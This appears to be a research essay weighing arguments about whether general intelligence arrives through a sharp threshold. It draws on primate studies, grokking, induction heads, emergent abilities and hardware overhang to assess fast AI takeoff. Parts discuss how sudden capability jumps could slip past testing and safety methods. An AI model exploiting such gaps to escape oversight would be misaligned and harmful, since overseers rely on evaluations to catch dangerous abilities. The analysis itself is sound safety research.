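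Apes raised with human culture don't catch up with humans, so culture can't explain the whole difference. Ai, a chimpanzee in Japan, learned to use numerals for small quantities, but each new number took her about as long as the one before. Children learn the first three or four number words slowly, then grasp that each next word in the list means one more. Kanzi, a bonobo who heard English from infancy, correctly followed 72% of 660 unfamiliar spoken requests, against 66% for a two-year-old girl, but unlike a child, he never went on to speak or sign in complex sentences. These cases suggest that chimpanzees and bonobos have some of the abilities that human intelligence depends on and lack others.

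Chimpanzees may lack something narrower than general intelligence, such as a talent for learning from others. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. Both groups did about equally well on tests of space, quantity and cause. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got about three-quarters right and the chimpanzees about a third. A talent for learning from others would be enough to start culture accumulating, without the kind of universal planner Ruthenis describes. But the study can't rule out a reasoning ability that develops only in older children.

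Other animals also do some of what that planner is supposed to do. In 2018 Auguste von Bayern and colleagues gave eight New Caledonian crows pieces that were each too short to reach some food. Four joined pieces into a longer tool without training or help. This is only one physical problem, in a species that uses sticks in the wild, and Penn and colleagues could reply that solving it didn't require reasoning about abstract relations. Still, planning with a new object appears to exist in a limited form, which counts against the view that a system either has this ability or lacks it.

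Together, these findings fit best with a change in the brain that let people create and absorb culture, followed by a long accumulation of culture that produced most of the visible results. They don't show that the change in the brain was all-or-nothing, and in 2013 Yudkowsky didn't think it was. He preferred to say that humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees, and wrote that if there is a true threshold of generality, humans are below it, since many people can't learn linear algebra.

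### A simple core in the cortex?

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues for a threshold from the anatomy of the brain rather than from the gap between species. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. He regards the whole sheet as more or less one learning algorithm, which starts with random settings and learns vision, language and reasoning from experience. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, which has about 3 billion letters, or less than 800 megabytes, and also has to specify the rest of the body. Yet this one design let humans invent computers and rockets, which had no obvious connection to life on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and that LLMs lack.

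The cortex is less uniform than this summary suggests. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) reports that neuron density varies between species, areas and layers, although neuroscientists once thought that columns of cortex held a constant number of neurons in all mammals. This doesn't weaken Byrnes's argument much, because one algorithm could run with different settings in different places.

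The genome is a harder problem for him. Its size limits how complicated the initial design can be, but we can infer little from it about what that design learns. The program that defines and trains an LLM is also short, and nearly all the complexity of the finished model comes from its data. A small genome is therefore evidence for a simple core, but not evidence that LLMs lack one. Cannell accepts nearly everything in Byrnes's description but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks evolution arrived at similar learning algorithms separately in primates, whales, elephants and birds, and that AI researchers have now rediscovered them as neural networks.

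The cortex is also much older than humans. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* (2026) notes that nearly all the brain structures and cell types in mice also occur in primates, although the species differ substantially. If the core is the algorithm that the mammalian cortex runs, then mice have it too, and something else must explain the difference between humans and chimpanzees. AI might still lack the core, but mice would have it and didn't take over the world, so having it isn't enough to produce a jump.

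Byrnes also answers the objection that if such a powerful algorithm existed, someone would already have found it. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely advance by sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. But he argues that an important idea can be simple and still take a long time to find, and he cites causal inference, the study of how to tell what causes what. Researchers were confused about it for decades before Judea Pearl and others set out a simple and elegant framework.

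### If the human jump came from culture

Ruthenis said that the argument depends on binary general intelligence and an agency overhang in reply to criticism from Cannell. In that exchange, Cannell argued that the human brain has no architectural advance worth mentioning apart from scale. An animal learns from its own lifetime, while a person can also learn from what many people discovered over many generations. This abruptly increased the amount of training data, and ability rose abruptly as a result. But Cannell stressed that this can happen only once. An LLM that has read much of what humanity has written already starts with that accumulated knowledge, so the human leap gives us no reason to expect another.

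Work by Lewis and Laland suggests how gradual changes in the brain could set off such an abrupt change. Citing it in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) notes that if each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, raising the chance to 95% doubles the expected length of the chain of people who pass it on. The expected length is 1/(1 − r), as in the series of ideas discussed earlier, with r now the chance of copying correctly. The average chain has 10 links at 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Slightly better memory or imitation could therefore make culture far more productive, with no new kind of reasoning.

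In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the alignment researcher Quintin Pope develops the culture reply into a case against the sharp left turn. He treats evolution as a slow outer process that adjusts genes once per generation, and learning as a fast inner process in each brain. If a brain updates itself twice a second for a generation of 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates while evolution makes one. In most species, nearly all of that learning is lost when the animal dies. But if people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. On this account, human ability was bound to take off once knowledge could pass between generations, even if brains improved smoothly.

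AI developers put most of their computing power into a single large training run and keep what it learns. They don't run a billion steps of learning, discard the result, make one small change to the design and start again, as evolution did. Researchers have tried training methods with an inner and an outer loop. Pope describes one that spent 10 to 40 times as much computing power on the inner loop as on the outer one, but other researchers later got about the same performance with almost all of the inner loop removed. Pope concludes that AI has no untapped billionfold gain that a breakthrough could release.

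Pope exaggerates how little other animals pass on, since many of them teach or imitate. He also goes too far in saying that evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that almost no historical comparison would meet this standard, because we can usually find some mechanism in the earlier case that doesn't apply to the later one. But Pope is right in his central criticism that if a bottleneck peculiar to evolution caused the human jump, the jump is poor evidence that intelligence itself has a threshold. He still thinks that AI could cause a fast takeoff by doing AI research or gathering its own training data, though he expects it to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture.

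A more serious reply is that AI has only part of what culture gave humans. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes divides cultural progress into three ingredients: producing and transmitting ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them without limit. He agrees with Pope that LLMs transmit ideas well. But a group of mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data from outside. Byrnes judged that the public AI models of the time couldn't do this to any significant degree, mainly because they had no good way to revise their own permanent knowledge. On this account, AI may still make a jump like the one culture gave humans. But that jump would depend on learning and memory, which could improve gradually, so the possibility of a jump isn't evidence for a binary threshold.

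Yudkowsky had considered the same possibility in 2013. He accepted that the ability to accumulate knowledge might bring a one-time gain, but asked how far past that threshold humans are. People pass on skills slowly, through speech and writing, whereas AI systems might copy complete skills to each other. He also gave the counterargument that most of the benefit may come from the first small amount of sharing, in which case perfect sharing would add much less.

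Ruthenis accepted much of Cannell's objection, agreeing that most of the brain's algorithms are learned, that both architecture and training data matter, and that AI won't go through a sharp transition by slowly building its own culture, because people already give it the data. But Ruthenis thought that having this data would make any remaining architectural step "that much sharper", because early humans with the right brains still had to wait for culture to develop, while an AI that gained the missing architecture would already have it.

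This is a good argument about how large the jump would be if an important piece is missing, but it isn't evidence that one is. Ruthenis tried to provide that evidence by asking what Cannell's general-purpose learner learns, if not algorithms, and whether people who learn to add are just memorising more sums than animals can. Cannell replied that most people memorise a small table of single-digit sums and a short procedure for longer ones. He agreed that brains learn algorithms, and that larger brains can learn more sophisticated ones. He also accepted that GPT-4 was weak at planning and still lacked a few components that intelligent brains have, but he expected that adding them would multiply its efficiency without breaking the trend. By the end, the two disagreed mainly about how much difference the missing components would make, and the evidence from human evolution doesn't settle that.

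### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano discounts the comparison with chimpanzees for a different reason. He argues, in a passage that Ngo quotes, that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes that would have made them much better at science could therefore go unused for millions of years. When the selection pressures changed, abilities that had not been selected for could improve very quickly. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so he expects them to build in generality early, while it is still weak.

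Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that evolution didn't select humans for building nuclear plants either. It selected them for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same brains turned out to be capable of nuclear engineering. In his view, a few genetic changes to an ape can therefore make it capable in many domains at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. This does show that broad ability can follow from a small change in design, at least when culture has thousands of years to build on it, but developers looking for broad ability might still find something useful on the way.

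Ngo finds Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing. He gives about even odds that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only about 30% that AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. The field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in *Perceptrons* (1969). Developers may also have to train AI on whatever is easiest to measure, and then they could miss valuable abilities for much the same reason that evolution did. Ngo adds that a new idea may help more when there is more computing power to apply it to. If so, the longer developers overlook the idea, the bigger the jump when someone finds it.

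## Whether neural networks gain abilities suddenly in training

Researchers can train the same neural network hundreds of times, save copies along the way and examine their inner workings. They can't rerun the evolution of human intelligence, so training offers a more direct test of whether abilities arrive suddenly. Ruthenis's *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* draws on a well-known result of such experiments, called grokking, and describes the arrival of general intelligence as "the theorized most extreme instance of grokking". In this account, gradient descent builds some machinery bit by bit, the machinery "snaps together" once it is complete, and the system abruptly becomes far more capable. Someone watching only the system's behaviour would miss the gradual build-up before the jump.

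### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. In their best-known example, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and the task is division. The researchers represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4. They trained the network on half of all possible equations and tested it on the other half.

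Within 1,000 training steps the network got nearly all the training equations right, but it had learned almost nothing about equations outside the training set. Many engineers would have concluded that it had only memorised its examples and stopped there, but Power and colleagues kept training it. It showed very little sign of solving unseen equations until about 100,000 steps, and it solved nearly all of them at close to a million steps.

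The rise in accuracy on unseen equations took up most of the training run, though it looks sudden on a chart that marks time in powers of ten. The delay also depended on a shortage of data. On a related task, when the network had barely enough examples to succeed, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the typical wait by 40–50%. With plenty of examples, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose roughly together.

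In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping around to 0 after 112, and worked out what was happening inside it. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, which it memorised quickly. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%.

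The finished network adds two numbers as if by turning a dial. It converts each number into an angle and turns the dial by both angles. To score a possible answer, it turns the dial back by that answer's angle and checks how close the dial is to its starting point. With a single dial, wrong answers next to the right one would score almost as well, so the network uses five dials that turn at different speeds, and only the right answer returns all five to the start.

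Knowing this, the researchers went back through the saved copies to see when the dials had appeared. They measured how well each copy did with only the part of its output that came from the five dials, and how much worse it did on the training pairs without that part.

| Epochs | Inside the network | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The dials gradually take over from memory | Still low |
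| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers disappear | Rises to nearly 100% |

Weight decay, a common part of training that constantly shrinks the network's adjustable numbers, removes the memorised answers. The dials solve the problem with smaller numbers than memorisation does, so weight decay favours them. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure, but Power and colleagues' best-known run used no weight decay, so there may be more than one route to grokking.

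This supports Ruthenis on one important point, since the network spent 8,000 epochs building a general method that its test scores did not reveal. But it is a poor model of a binary property, because the network had a partial version of the method throughout that time, and that version kept getting stronger. Accuracy jumped when the network lost its memorised answers, after the method had formed, so the jump did not come from adding a final piece of the method.

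Grokking also requires a network to memorise a small set of examples long before it finds the rule. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough data, the gap between the network's performance on seen and unseen pairs vanished. The network still improved on both rather suddenly, so abrupt learning doesn't depend on grokking. Language models train on enormous amounts of text, so abrupt learning without grokking is more relevant to them.

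### Induction heads

The best-studied case in language models is a small circuit called an induction head. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training at the AI company Anthropic. They were studying learning from context, a model's ability to use the earlier part of a text to predict the later part.

An attention head is a component that controls which earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) the network draws on for its next prediction. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever came next. It depends on a head in an earlier layer, which labels each token with the one before it. For example, "Dursleys" appears several times in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, so a model with induction heads that reaches "The Durs" will give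 "leys" a high probability. The rule works for any tokens, including random ones the model has never seen together. But it can also mislead models with induction heads, which were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

To measure learning from context, Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicted the 500th token of a text with how well it predicted the 50th. Early in training, the difference in prediction error was under 0.15 nats. It rose to roughly 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same period in which induction heads formed, and stayed there for the rest of the run. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Models of very different sizes reached about the same gap.

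In small models, the link between induction heads and learning from context is clearly causal. When the researchers disabled the induction heads in models made only of attention layers, almost all the learning from context disappeared. One-layer transformers can't chain two heads together, and they made the transition only after a small design change let a single head see the preceding token. For large models the evidence is only a correlation, and the researchers had as few as 15 saved copies of the model from each training run.

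Induction heads resemble Ruthenis's picture more closely than grokking does. They are a general-purpose mechanism that forms quickly and helps with many kinds of text at once. The improvement was broad enough to show up as a bump in the model's average error, whereas a gain in arithmetic alone would not be visible there. In the large models, the transition began about 1% of the way through training and ended at about 2%, which would be about a day in a three-month run.

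Yet forming induction heads didn't make the models powerful. They still had nearly all their training ahead, and they needed it to acquire the knowledge and skills that make a language model useful. Induction heads form before that knowledge, so we can't use them to test the idea of an overhang, in which the knowledge comes first.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers can also look for jumps by comparing finished models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems, but those with 13 billion or more did much better.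 Google's LaMDA models didn't make the same jump until 68 billion.

Wei and colleagues listed more than 20 such abilities. Most appeared in models trained with between about 10²² and 5 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. This clustering might reflect a common cause, but developers had trained models at only a few sizes, so many abilities would have seemed to appear together even without one. Across the full list, the amount of training computation at which an ability appeared varied by a factor of more than 20,000, which doesn't look like a single threshold.

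One of their cases shows the risk of inferring a missing mechanism from a failure. The Word in Context test asks a model to judge whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the design or the training objective might be at fault. Google's much larger PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task takes 20 independent steps and one mistake ruins it. The chance of completing the task is the accuracy per step raised to the 20th power.

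| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The model's skill improves steadily, while it goes from almost never getting the whole answer right to usually getting it right. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the steps in real tasks aren't independent, because an early mistake can cause later ones and a model may catch its own errors. Treating the steps as independent still worked well as an approximation on arithmetic problems that they gave to four models in the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions, even the small models did better than chance under all-or-nothing scoring. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing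 scoring methods.

Wei and colleagues had already agreed that strict scoring could hide gradual improvement, but they thought this explanation was incomplete because some multiple-choice tests also showed jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, since a model gets no credit until it gives the right option the highest probability. When they scored LaMDA on the probability it gave each option, the jumps disappeared.

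This explains many sudden jumps well without a new mechanism, but the jumps still matter. Someone who wants a working program or a valid proof has little use for one that is 95% correct, so the strict score is the right one for them. The usefulness of AI can therefore rise sharply while its underlying skill improves slowly. The same arithmetic applies to the length of task that an agent can finish.

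How sharply an ability appears depends on how fast errors fall. If ten times as much computing power halved the error rate per step, then raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% would take about 2,000 times as much. The gain might look like a jump on a chart of model sizes, but developers would have to build several generations of models to achieve it, and anyone who measured accuracy on single steps could anticipate it.

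### What repeated training runs show

Later experiments suggest that Schaeffer and colleagues explained much of the evidence but not all of it. Most studies of scale train one model of each size, because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers hundreds of times, changing only the random starting point among models of the same size. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups. Some had learned a method that worked for longer numbers, and others failed badly.

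As the models got larger, the share of them that succeeded rose gradually. If the chance of success goes from 40% to 60%, the most common result switches from failure to success, and a researcher who trains one model of each size may see what looks like a sudden breakthrough. Training many models of each size shows that the size at which the breakthrough appeared was due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues also tested real language models, from the Qwen2.5 family. They replaced part of the last layers with random numbers, then continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most copies of the smaller model, at half a billion parameters, scored near zero. With 10% they split into two groups, and with more than 20% they all did about as well as guessing or better. A model three times the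 size had no failures at 10%. The split remained when the researchers measured probabilities instead of right answers, so strict scoring didn't cause it. However, the failing copies mostly lacked only a modest skill, answering in the multiple-choice format.

The addition experiments also showed a real threshold. One-layer models never managed to add the longer numbers, however wide they were, while at three layers some models suddenly did very well. But this threshold was far below the size at which most runs succeeded. When arguing that general intelligence might resemble Turing-completeness, cfoster0 expected this pattern of a sharp, low threshold followed by a long climb. The second layer that transformers need to form induction heads is another low threshold.

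In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined when models gain skills during training. They studied the Pythia models, a public set with many saved copies from each training run, using ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They tested simple skills such as repeating a sequence. Typically, the probability a model assigned to the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between two copies saved 1,000 steps apart, in a run of 143,000 steps. The timing of this jump varied from run to run, but it generally came earlier in larger models.

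The jump coincided with a change in which parts of the input certain attention heads attended to. To test whether this change caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took a copy of the network saved just before the jump and made up to 16 of its heads attend where they would afterward. This recovered most of the skill, so the rest of the machinery for it must already have been in place.

This is good evidence for the kind of process Ruthenis describes, in which a small addition can enable abilities that other parts of the network already support. But the scale was very different, since the skills were elementary and the models had fewer than a billion parameters. The transplant also went back only one saved copy of the model, so the supporting parts may not have been in place for long before the ability appeared. None of these experiments found a transition as fast as the "few steps" in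 which Ruthenis expects a weak general intelligence to become strongly superhuman.

Other evidence is mixed on how common such jumps are. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including the length of the words a model produced and the range of its vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. Strict scoring cannot easily explain this result. But *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found that, on tasks where larger models seemed to make sudden breakthroughs, performance mostly grew smoothly over a training run.

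### From single skills to general ability

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for why a network's average error falls smoothly even if single skills often arrive suddenly. In this account, a network learns separate skills one at a time, starting with those that are useful most often. Each skill arrives all at once, but there are very many of them and most are rarely useful, so together they produce the smooth curve that researchers observe.

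Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found jumps that the average error had hidden. They trained a model to add three-digit numbers and tracked the error on each example separately. Examples whose errors fell at the same time involved the same digit position. They then separated the changes in the network's parameters by direction, and found another group of examples that depended on carrying a digit.

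Sudden skills can therefore add up to gradual general progress, but only if they arrive at different times. Suppose a model will learn 1,000 equally important skills, each in an instant. If it learns them one by one, its overall ability never rises by more than 0.1% of the total at once. If 300 of them depend on the same missing component, its ability rises by 30% of the total when that component forms. So whether general ability jumps depends mainly on how many skills need the same missing component, rather than on how many skills are sudden. Ruthenis in effect claims that a very large number of skills depend on one such component.

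Michaud and colleagues' model gives a reason to doubt that a universal planner would emerge late in training. If networks learn the most widely useful things first, jumps in ability should get smaller as training goes on. Induction heads fit this pattern, because they help with nearly all text and form in the first few per cent of training. A universal planner would help with nearly every difficult task, so we might expect developers to have seen at least a rudimentary one long before their models contained as much knowledge as they do now.

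This isn't decisive, because when a network learns something doesn't depend only on how useful it is. Baherwani and colleagues also trained models on artificial puzzles with the same rule but increasingly long sequences. The models learned easily with short sequences but made no progress in 10,000 steps with the longest. When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the right part of the sequence, the models learned almost at once. So a very useful component can still form late if it is hard for gradient descent to find. Ruthenis could add that predicting text rewards planning only weakly, so a planner might not form until developers train for it directly.

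The experiments therefore do not rule out a late, general jump, but they provide no example of one. The only broad transition among them came early, and the later ones involved particular skills. Most of these models were tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence about the largest systems. Even so, Ruthenis needs to explain why one part would be useful nearly everywhere, hard to learn, and missing from models that have learned so much else.

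### Whether a smooth internal measure can give warning

It is easy to forecast a model's overall prediction error but not its particular skills. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published data on how performance on individual tasks changes as overall error falls. Only 39% of cases closely followed the linear trend that forecasters had hoped for, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. The order in which skills arrive may be easier to predict than their timing. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) mentions earlier work in which models learned mathematical skills in roughly the order that schools teach them, even though the training data came in random order.

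Timing can be predictable in a simple enough case. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified transformer on a minimal version of the task. It shows that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples the time. The researchers could derive this because they knew exactly which mechanism would form.

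Nanda and colleagues' dial measurements are the clearest example of a smooth internal quantity that moves before a visible jump. But they found the five dials by studying the finished network and then looked for them in earlier copies, so nobody could have applied that measure during the original run. They also said they had no general way to predict when the jump would come, even though they understood this network almost completely.

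Researchers have more recently looked for warning signs that don't require knowing what the network is about to learn. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) used SCAN, a task where a network translates simple commands into sequences of actions. Of 13 training runs, 12 grokked, and in 11 of those a measure of the geometry around the network's current settings spiked before accuracy rose. The spike came a little under halfway to the jump in the fastest runs, but only 2.6% of the way there in the slowest.

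That is plenty of warning, but the timing is imprecise. A developer who saw the spike at step 1,000 could expect the jump anywhere from about step 2,000 to step 38,000, unless other features of the run narrowed the range. Because nearly every run grokked, these results also give little idea of how often the measure would raise a false alarm. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports how much warning its method gives at each rate of false alarms. The method is meant to flag the period in which a transition happens, not to explain the cause.

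Whether such methods would work on general intelligence depends partly on why performance stays flat before a jump. In the modular addition network, a method grew steadily inside while test scores stayed low, so there was something to measure. In Baherwani and colleagues' hardest puzzles, the network may have been searching without success, which would leave much less to detect until shortly before the jump. Ruthenis expects general intelligence to build up gradually, which would make it easier to detect as it forms during training. But a measure as specific as the five dials would require knowing what the machinery of general intelligence looks like, and a general alarm wouldn't show which ability was about to appear.

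Ordinary testing is not a reliable way to catch sudden gains in ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI, points out that a model's internals and its behaviour can change at different times. If a small amount of extra training can produce a new ability, tests of a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one. A transition as quick as the formation of induction heads could begin and end between two weekly tests.

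## How an agency overhang would turn a threshold into a jump

Ruthenis grants in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that a system could cross a threshold in general intelligence and remain unimpressive for some time. The new component might have little computing power, the rest of the system might seldom use it or might direct it badly, or learned habits might override it. People differ in the same four ways, although they are all generally intelligent.

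A threshold by itself therefore allows a period of weak general AI, in which people could make mistakes and learn from them. Ruthenis doubts that they would learn much, because the older machinery would still produce nearly all of the system's behaviour and the new component would contribute only "a rounding error". A safety method that ignored the new component would do well in tests, and one that concentrated on it would seem a waste of effort. Researchers would develop methods suited to the older machinery, and these would fail once the new component controlled the system's behaviour.

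This warning is fair for the earliest stage but less convincing if the weak period is long. If the component's share of the behaviour grew from 1% to 50% over several years, researchers would see their methods fail more and more often and have reason to look for the cause. So Ruthenis's conclusion that people couldn't learn by trial and error depends on the agency overhang making the weak period short.

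### What the missing piece would inherit

Developers train LLMs with enormous amounts of computing power, and in 2023 they did so mainly to predict text. Ruthenis observed that this training didn't really aim to make models pursue goals flexibly, and that arguably nobody knew how to train for that. The models were still very capable. Ruthenis reasoned that if they lacked general intelligence, their capability had to come from something like instincts, far more advanced than those of any animal. If someone then found a way to encourage general intelligence even slightly, and tried it on a model of the usual size, the first general system would have far more computing power and training than general intelligence requires. Ruthenis expects its general intelligence to be as far ahead of humans' as LLMs' instincts are ahead of human instincts.

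Ruthenis relies here on the blogger nostalgebraist, who in 2022 described a group of abilities called "autonomy". An autonomous system would operate for months or years at a stretch. It would remember a particular event from long ago when it became relevant, and reinterpret old experiences in light of new evidence. If it learned that a war had ended, it would act accordingly in every context. It would keep the knowledge it was likely to need, and new learning would rarely damage old skills. While playing a video game it would keep track of its goals outside the game, and if someone moved it to a different-looking room, it wouldn't conclude that it had a new task.

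The models of 2022 generally did none of this, and nostalgebraist pointed out that nobody was asking them to. GPT-3 learned a great deal in training, but its parameters stayed fixed afterward. It could use whatever was in the current text, but kept none of it once the text ended. nostalgebraist thought autonomy might need very different methods, in which case further progress with existing ones wouldn't bring it any closer. But a few simple tricks might also be enough, and people might have missed them because so few had looked. Images and text had seemed just as hard until people found the right network designs.

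An agency overhang requires something like those simple tricks, but the jump might still not happen. Long memory, stable learning and persistence with a goal look like separate engineering problems, and nostalgebraist wasn't sure how closely they were related. If developers solve them one at a time, each solution will put part of the stored knowledge to use, instead of all of it being used at once. Ruthenis's argument requires all three to follow from one missing ability.

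How much that ability can build on existing AI also depends on how it arrives. If it forms inside an existing LLM through further training, the model's knowledge is already there, in a form that at least some of the network can use. If it needs a new design, which Ruthenis compares to the invention of the transformer, the new network can't simply reuse the old one's weights. Its developers would still have the chips, the text and the engineering experience, and the network could look things up in an LLM. But it would have to relearn whatever it needed to know without looking it up. A developer with enough chips could do this in one large training run, so a jump would still be possible, though more of it would depend on new training.

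A surplus may also fail to fix all four weaknesses that Ruthenis lists. A larger network can give the new component more room, and a model trained on many texts about how to think may learn to direct itself sooner. But a larger network also has better habits, because it has learned good responses to more situations. Where those habits already work, training puts little pressure on the network to shift control to a new and clumsy component.

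Ruthenis answers in a footnote that general intelligence might grow out of an advanced planning module that already had plenty of memory and authority. It would then be powerful from the start, as Ruthenis expects. But a planning module with that much influence would already give the system a good deal of agency, so the more smoothly general intelligence could take over, the smaller the gap in agency it would fill. Developers would probably also have noticed the module's effects.

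### The older argument from spare hardware

Before LLMs, people who expected a sudden takeoff often had in mind a *hardware overhang*, as Yudkowsky did in 2008. In a hardware overhang, the world has more than enough computing power and lacks only the right program.

Chess provides a measured example of a hardware overhang. In 1997 IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. hippke reports in *Measuring hardware overhang* that the modern program Stockfish plays at the same level on an ordinary PC processor from 1994. Desktop PCs were therefore powerful enough for world-class chess three years before Deep Blue's victory. Better software was worth about a hundredfold increase in computing power, or ten years of hardware progress.

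However, chess programmers found that gain bit by bit, across successive programs. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* identifies one jump in computer chess ratings, in 2007, equal to a little over five years of earlier progress. An overhang can look huge in retrospect even if people used it up gradually.

A participant in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019) made a general objection of this kind, arguing that any AI that uses spare hardware well will follow a slightly earlier one whose slightly worse algorithms use the same hardware a little less well. The surplus therefore makes both of them stronger without opening a gap between them. Another participant replied that this assumes gradual improvement. If using the hardware requires one conceptual breakthrough, an AI built before the breakthrough can't use the surplus, and the first one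 built after it has a sudden advantage over all earlier ones.

Each of them is right given their own assumption about breakthroughs, so the dispute depends on whether there is a threshold. AI Impacts reaches a similar conclusion about the argument that a developer could run a vast number of copies of an AI on the machines that trained it. All software is easy to copy, but a new program normally replaces one that is only slightly worse. AI Impacts thinks easy copying "may amplify the effects of existing discontinuities", but finds it hard to see how it could introduce one. Likewise, an agency overhang can make a jump larger, but it cannot create one unless premise 1 is true.

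Some people concluded that AI companies should race ahead, reasoning that if the best AI systems always needed a large share of the world's chips, no breakthrough could suddenly put thousands of them to work. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this argument. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might discover algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand AIs run instead. There is certainly room for improvement, since a data centre uses as much power as a small city and a person about as much as a large light bulb. This is a plausible route to a fast takeoff, but it doesn't require a missing ability, because the AI creates the surplus computing power by doing research.

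The stock of spare hardware is now fairly small. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the world total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If those three companies suddenly had all the world's AI chips, they would gain only as much computing power as they would from 12 to 16 months of growth at that rate.

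Money that companies could spend on chips is a surplus in a looser sense, and it takes longer to use. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Jones worried that GPT-3, which appeared in 2020, would set off projects a hundred times larger within months. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes nearly three years. Companies that can afford a larger project still have to obtain the chips and build data centers for them. An agency overhang would avoid most of this delay because its surplus is already in the models or in the machines that trained them.

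### How large the overhang is

Let M be the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a minimal general intelligence once the missing piece is available, C the number used in the largest current training run, and g the factor by which the largest run grows each year. The overhang is C/M, or log(C/M) / log(g) when measured in years of scaling. For example, if M is 10²⁴, C is 10²⁷ and g is 4, the overhang is a factor of 1,000, and finding the missing piece would provide the equivalent of about five years of scaling at once.

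Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* provides estimates for C and g. It charts the total computation used to train each model, including any training after the first stage. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported that the highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that training computation for notable models had grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. About half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so a larger training run may exist.

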